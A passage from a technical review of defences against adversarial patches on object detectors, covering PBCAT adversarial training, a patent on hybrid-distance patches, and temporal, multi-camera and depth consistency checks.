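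Distance should make an adaptive attack harder. A patch meant to work from 4 to 40 m must fool the detector and evade the defence over the whole range, and a pattern that evades the defence up close may not do so from far away. But the defence may also fail at long range because the patch is too small to find, even if the attacker does nothing to evade it. The adaptive tests used digital images and did not separate the results by distance, so they do not show which effect is larger.

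### Training the detector to withstand patches

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. In each step, the program first alters the training images to make the detector fail, then adjusts the detector's weights $\theta$ so that it succeeds on the altered images:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,L_{\text{det}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of alteration. The first is a patch placed at random on half of the objects, which can change each pixel by up to a quarter of the full brightness range. The program divides each patch into 64 squares and keeps only the half that affect the detector most. The second alteration covers the whole image and changes each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255.

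The patch's side depends on the width $w$ and height $h$ of the object's box:

$$s=\frac{\sqrt{2}}{5}\sqrt{w^2+h^2}$$

For a person 1.7 m tall whose box is half a metre wide, this corresponds to a patch of about 50 cm at any distance. The patches in training therefore vary in image size as much as the objects in the photographs do. But the training doesn't simulate foreshortening or the blur and haze of a distant view. Also, a patch less than 8 pixels wide cannot be divided into 64 parts.

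The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision in Li and colleagues' tests against attackers who knew the defence. The square patch is from Thys and colleagues. The two clothing patterns, tested on rendered people, are Hu and colleagues' repeating pattern and a later design that resembles camouflage.

| Defence | No attack | Square patch | Repeating clothing pattern | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
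| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| LGS | 95.9% | 24.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| SAC | 96.2% | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 47.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Training with faint changes only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

The methods that find and cover a patch failed almost completely against adversarial clothing. Even a perfect outline of the pattern would help little, because covering the pattern would cover most of the person. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it leaves the image unchanged.

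Training on patches alone gave a precision of 35.4% against the square patch, slightly below the ordinary detector's 37.3%. Adding the faint changes raised this to 72.8%, and selecting the most damaging squares raised it to 77.6%. With 16 squares per patch instead of 64, doubling the training patch's side length lowered precision from 78.3% to 63.4%, possibly because a very large patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

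PBCAT lowered precision on ordinary photographs by 0.8 points. It adds computation only during training, which took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training with faint changes only. The benefit varied between detectors. On FCOS, a one-stage detector, precision against the square patch was 58.0%, compared with 53.9% for the ordinary version. Li and colleagues did not test YOLO models because the method needs a network already adversarially trained on a large image collection, and none was available for YOLO.

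The physical evidence is four videos of people in adversarial clothing, in which the trained detector found the wearers in most frames. The paper does not give rates by distance or angle. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are sufficient because attacks usually work less well after printing. That is reasonable for PBCAT, which does not have to locate the patch, but it should not be assumed for every defence, because printing can also weaken the defence, as PAD illustrates.

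### Training data from patches that work at several distances

*Detecting hybdrid-distance adversarial patches* (US patent 11,875,489, filed 30 June 2021, granted 16 January 2024) proposes training detectors on patches that work both near and far. The method trains one program to generate near patches, another to generate far patches, and a third to combine them into a hybrid. One combination puts a near pattern in the centre and a far pattern around it, much like the nested poster of Zhao and colleagues. The method then inserts the hybrid into photographs at different apparent distances and trains the detector to find the objects despite the patch.

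The patent illustrates the idea with hypothetical success rates. A near patch works 95% of the time up close and 3% far away, a far patch works 13% and 89% of the time, and a hybrid works 90% and 82% of the time. The hybrid loses only 5 and 7 points compared with the specialised patches, so the patent assumes a very mild conflict between near and far views.

In the 2025 evaluation, retraining on a wider variety of examples made defences better at finding unfamiliar patches, which gives some reason to expect a benefit. But those defences learned to locate patches, whereas the patent's method trains the object detector itself. In *PBCAT*, training a detector with patches alone gave no protection against an attacker who optimised a new patch on the trained detector. Hybrid patches might do better, but a fair test would have to let the attacker make new ones after the training and report the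 results at each distance.

### Checks over time, between cameras and against depth

All 11 defences in the 2025 evaluation work on single images. A system with video, several cameras or a depth sensor can also check whether its detections agree. The evaluation did not measure such checks, and the arguments below are geometric.

A check over time can catch a patch that works only at some distances and angles. A program that follows an object through the video could flag a change of label, like the one from sports ball to cake on a stop sign made by Chen and colleagues, since real objects do not turn into other objects as a car approaches. A patch that works over a wider range causes fewer such changes, so one that works at every distance weakens this check as well as the detector. The check adds almost nothing when a fixed camera films someone standing still. The trackers in driving systems,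 discussed earlier, use the same kind of information.

Two cameras can view a patch from different angles at the same moment. Cheng and colleagues found that adversarial clothing hid its wearer in an average of 76% of images from the front and 61% from the side. At those rates, a front camera and a side camera would both miss the person 46% of the time if their failures were independent, or between 37% and 61% of the time depending on how often the failures coincide. These are the attack's success rates if one detection is enough to raise the alarm. Requiring both cameras to agree would make appearing attacks harder and hiding attacks easier.

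A depth sensor measures where surfaces are, whatever pattern is printed on them. It can show that something is standing in the road even if a patch hides the person from the detector. It can also expose a false person on a poster, because the poster is flat. It is less useful for stop signs, which are flat too, and it cannot distinguish a hidden stop sign from any other panel of the same shape.

An object's apparent size can also be checked against its measured distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 60 cm poster at 10 m is 60 pixels wide. If the detector reports it as a normal stop sign 76 cm wide, that width implies a distance of 12.7 m, which contradicts the sensor's reading of 10 m. At 40 m, the poster is only 15 pixels wide, and a detection box 4 pixels too wide would make the two distances agree. An attacker could defeat the check at every distance by printing the poster at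 the size of a real sign.
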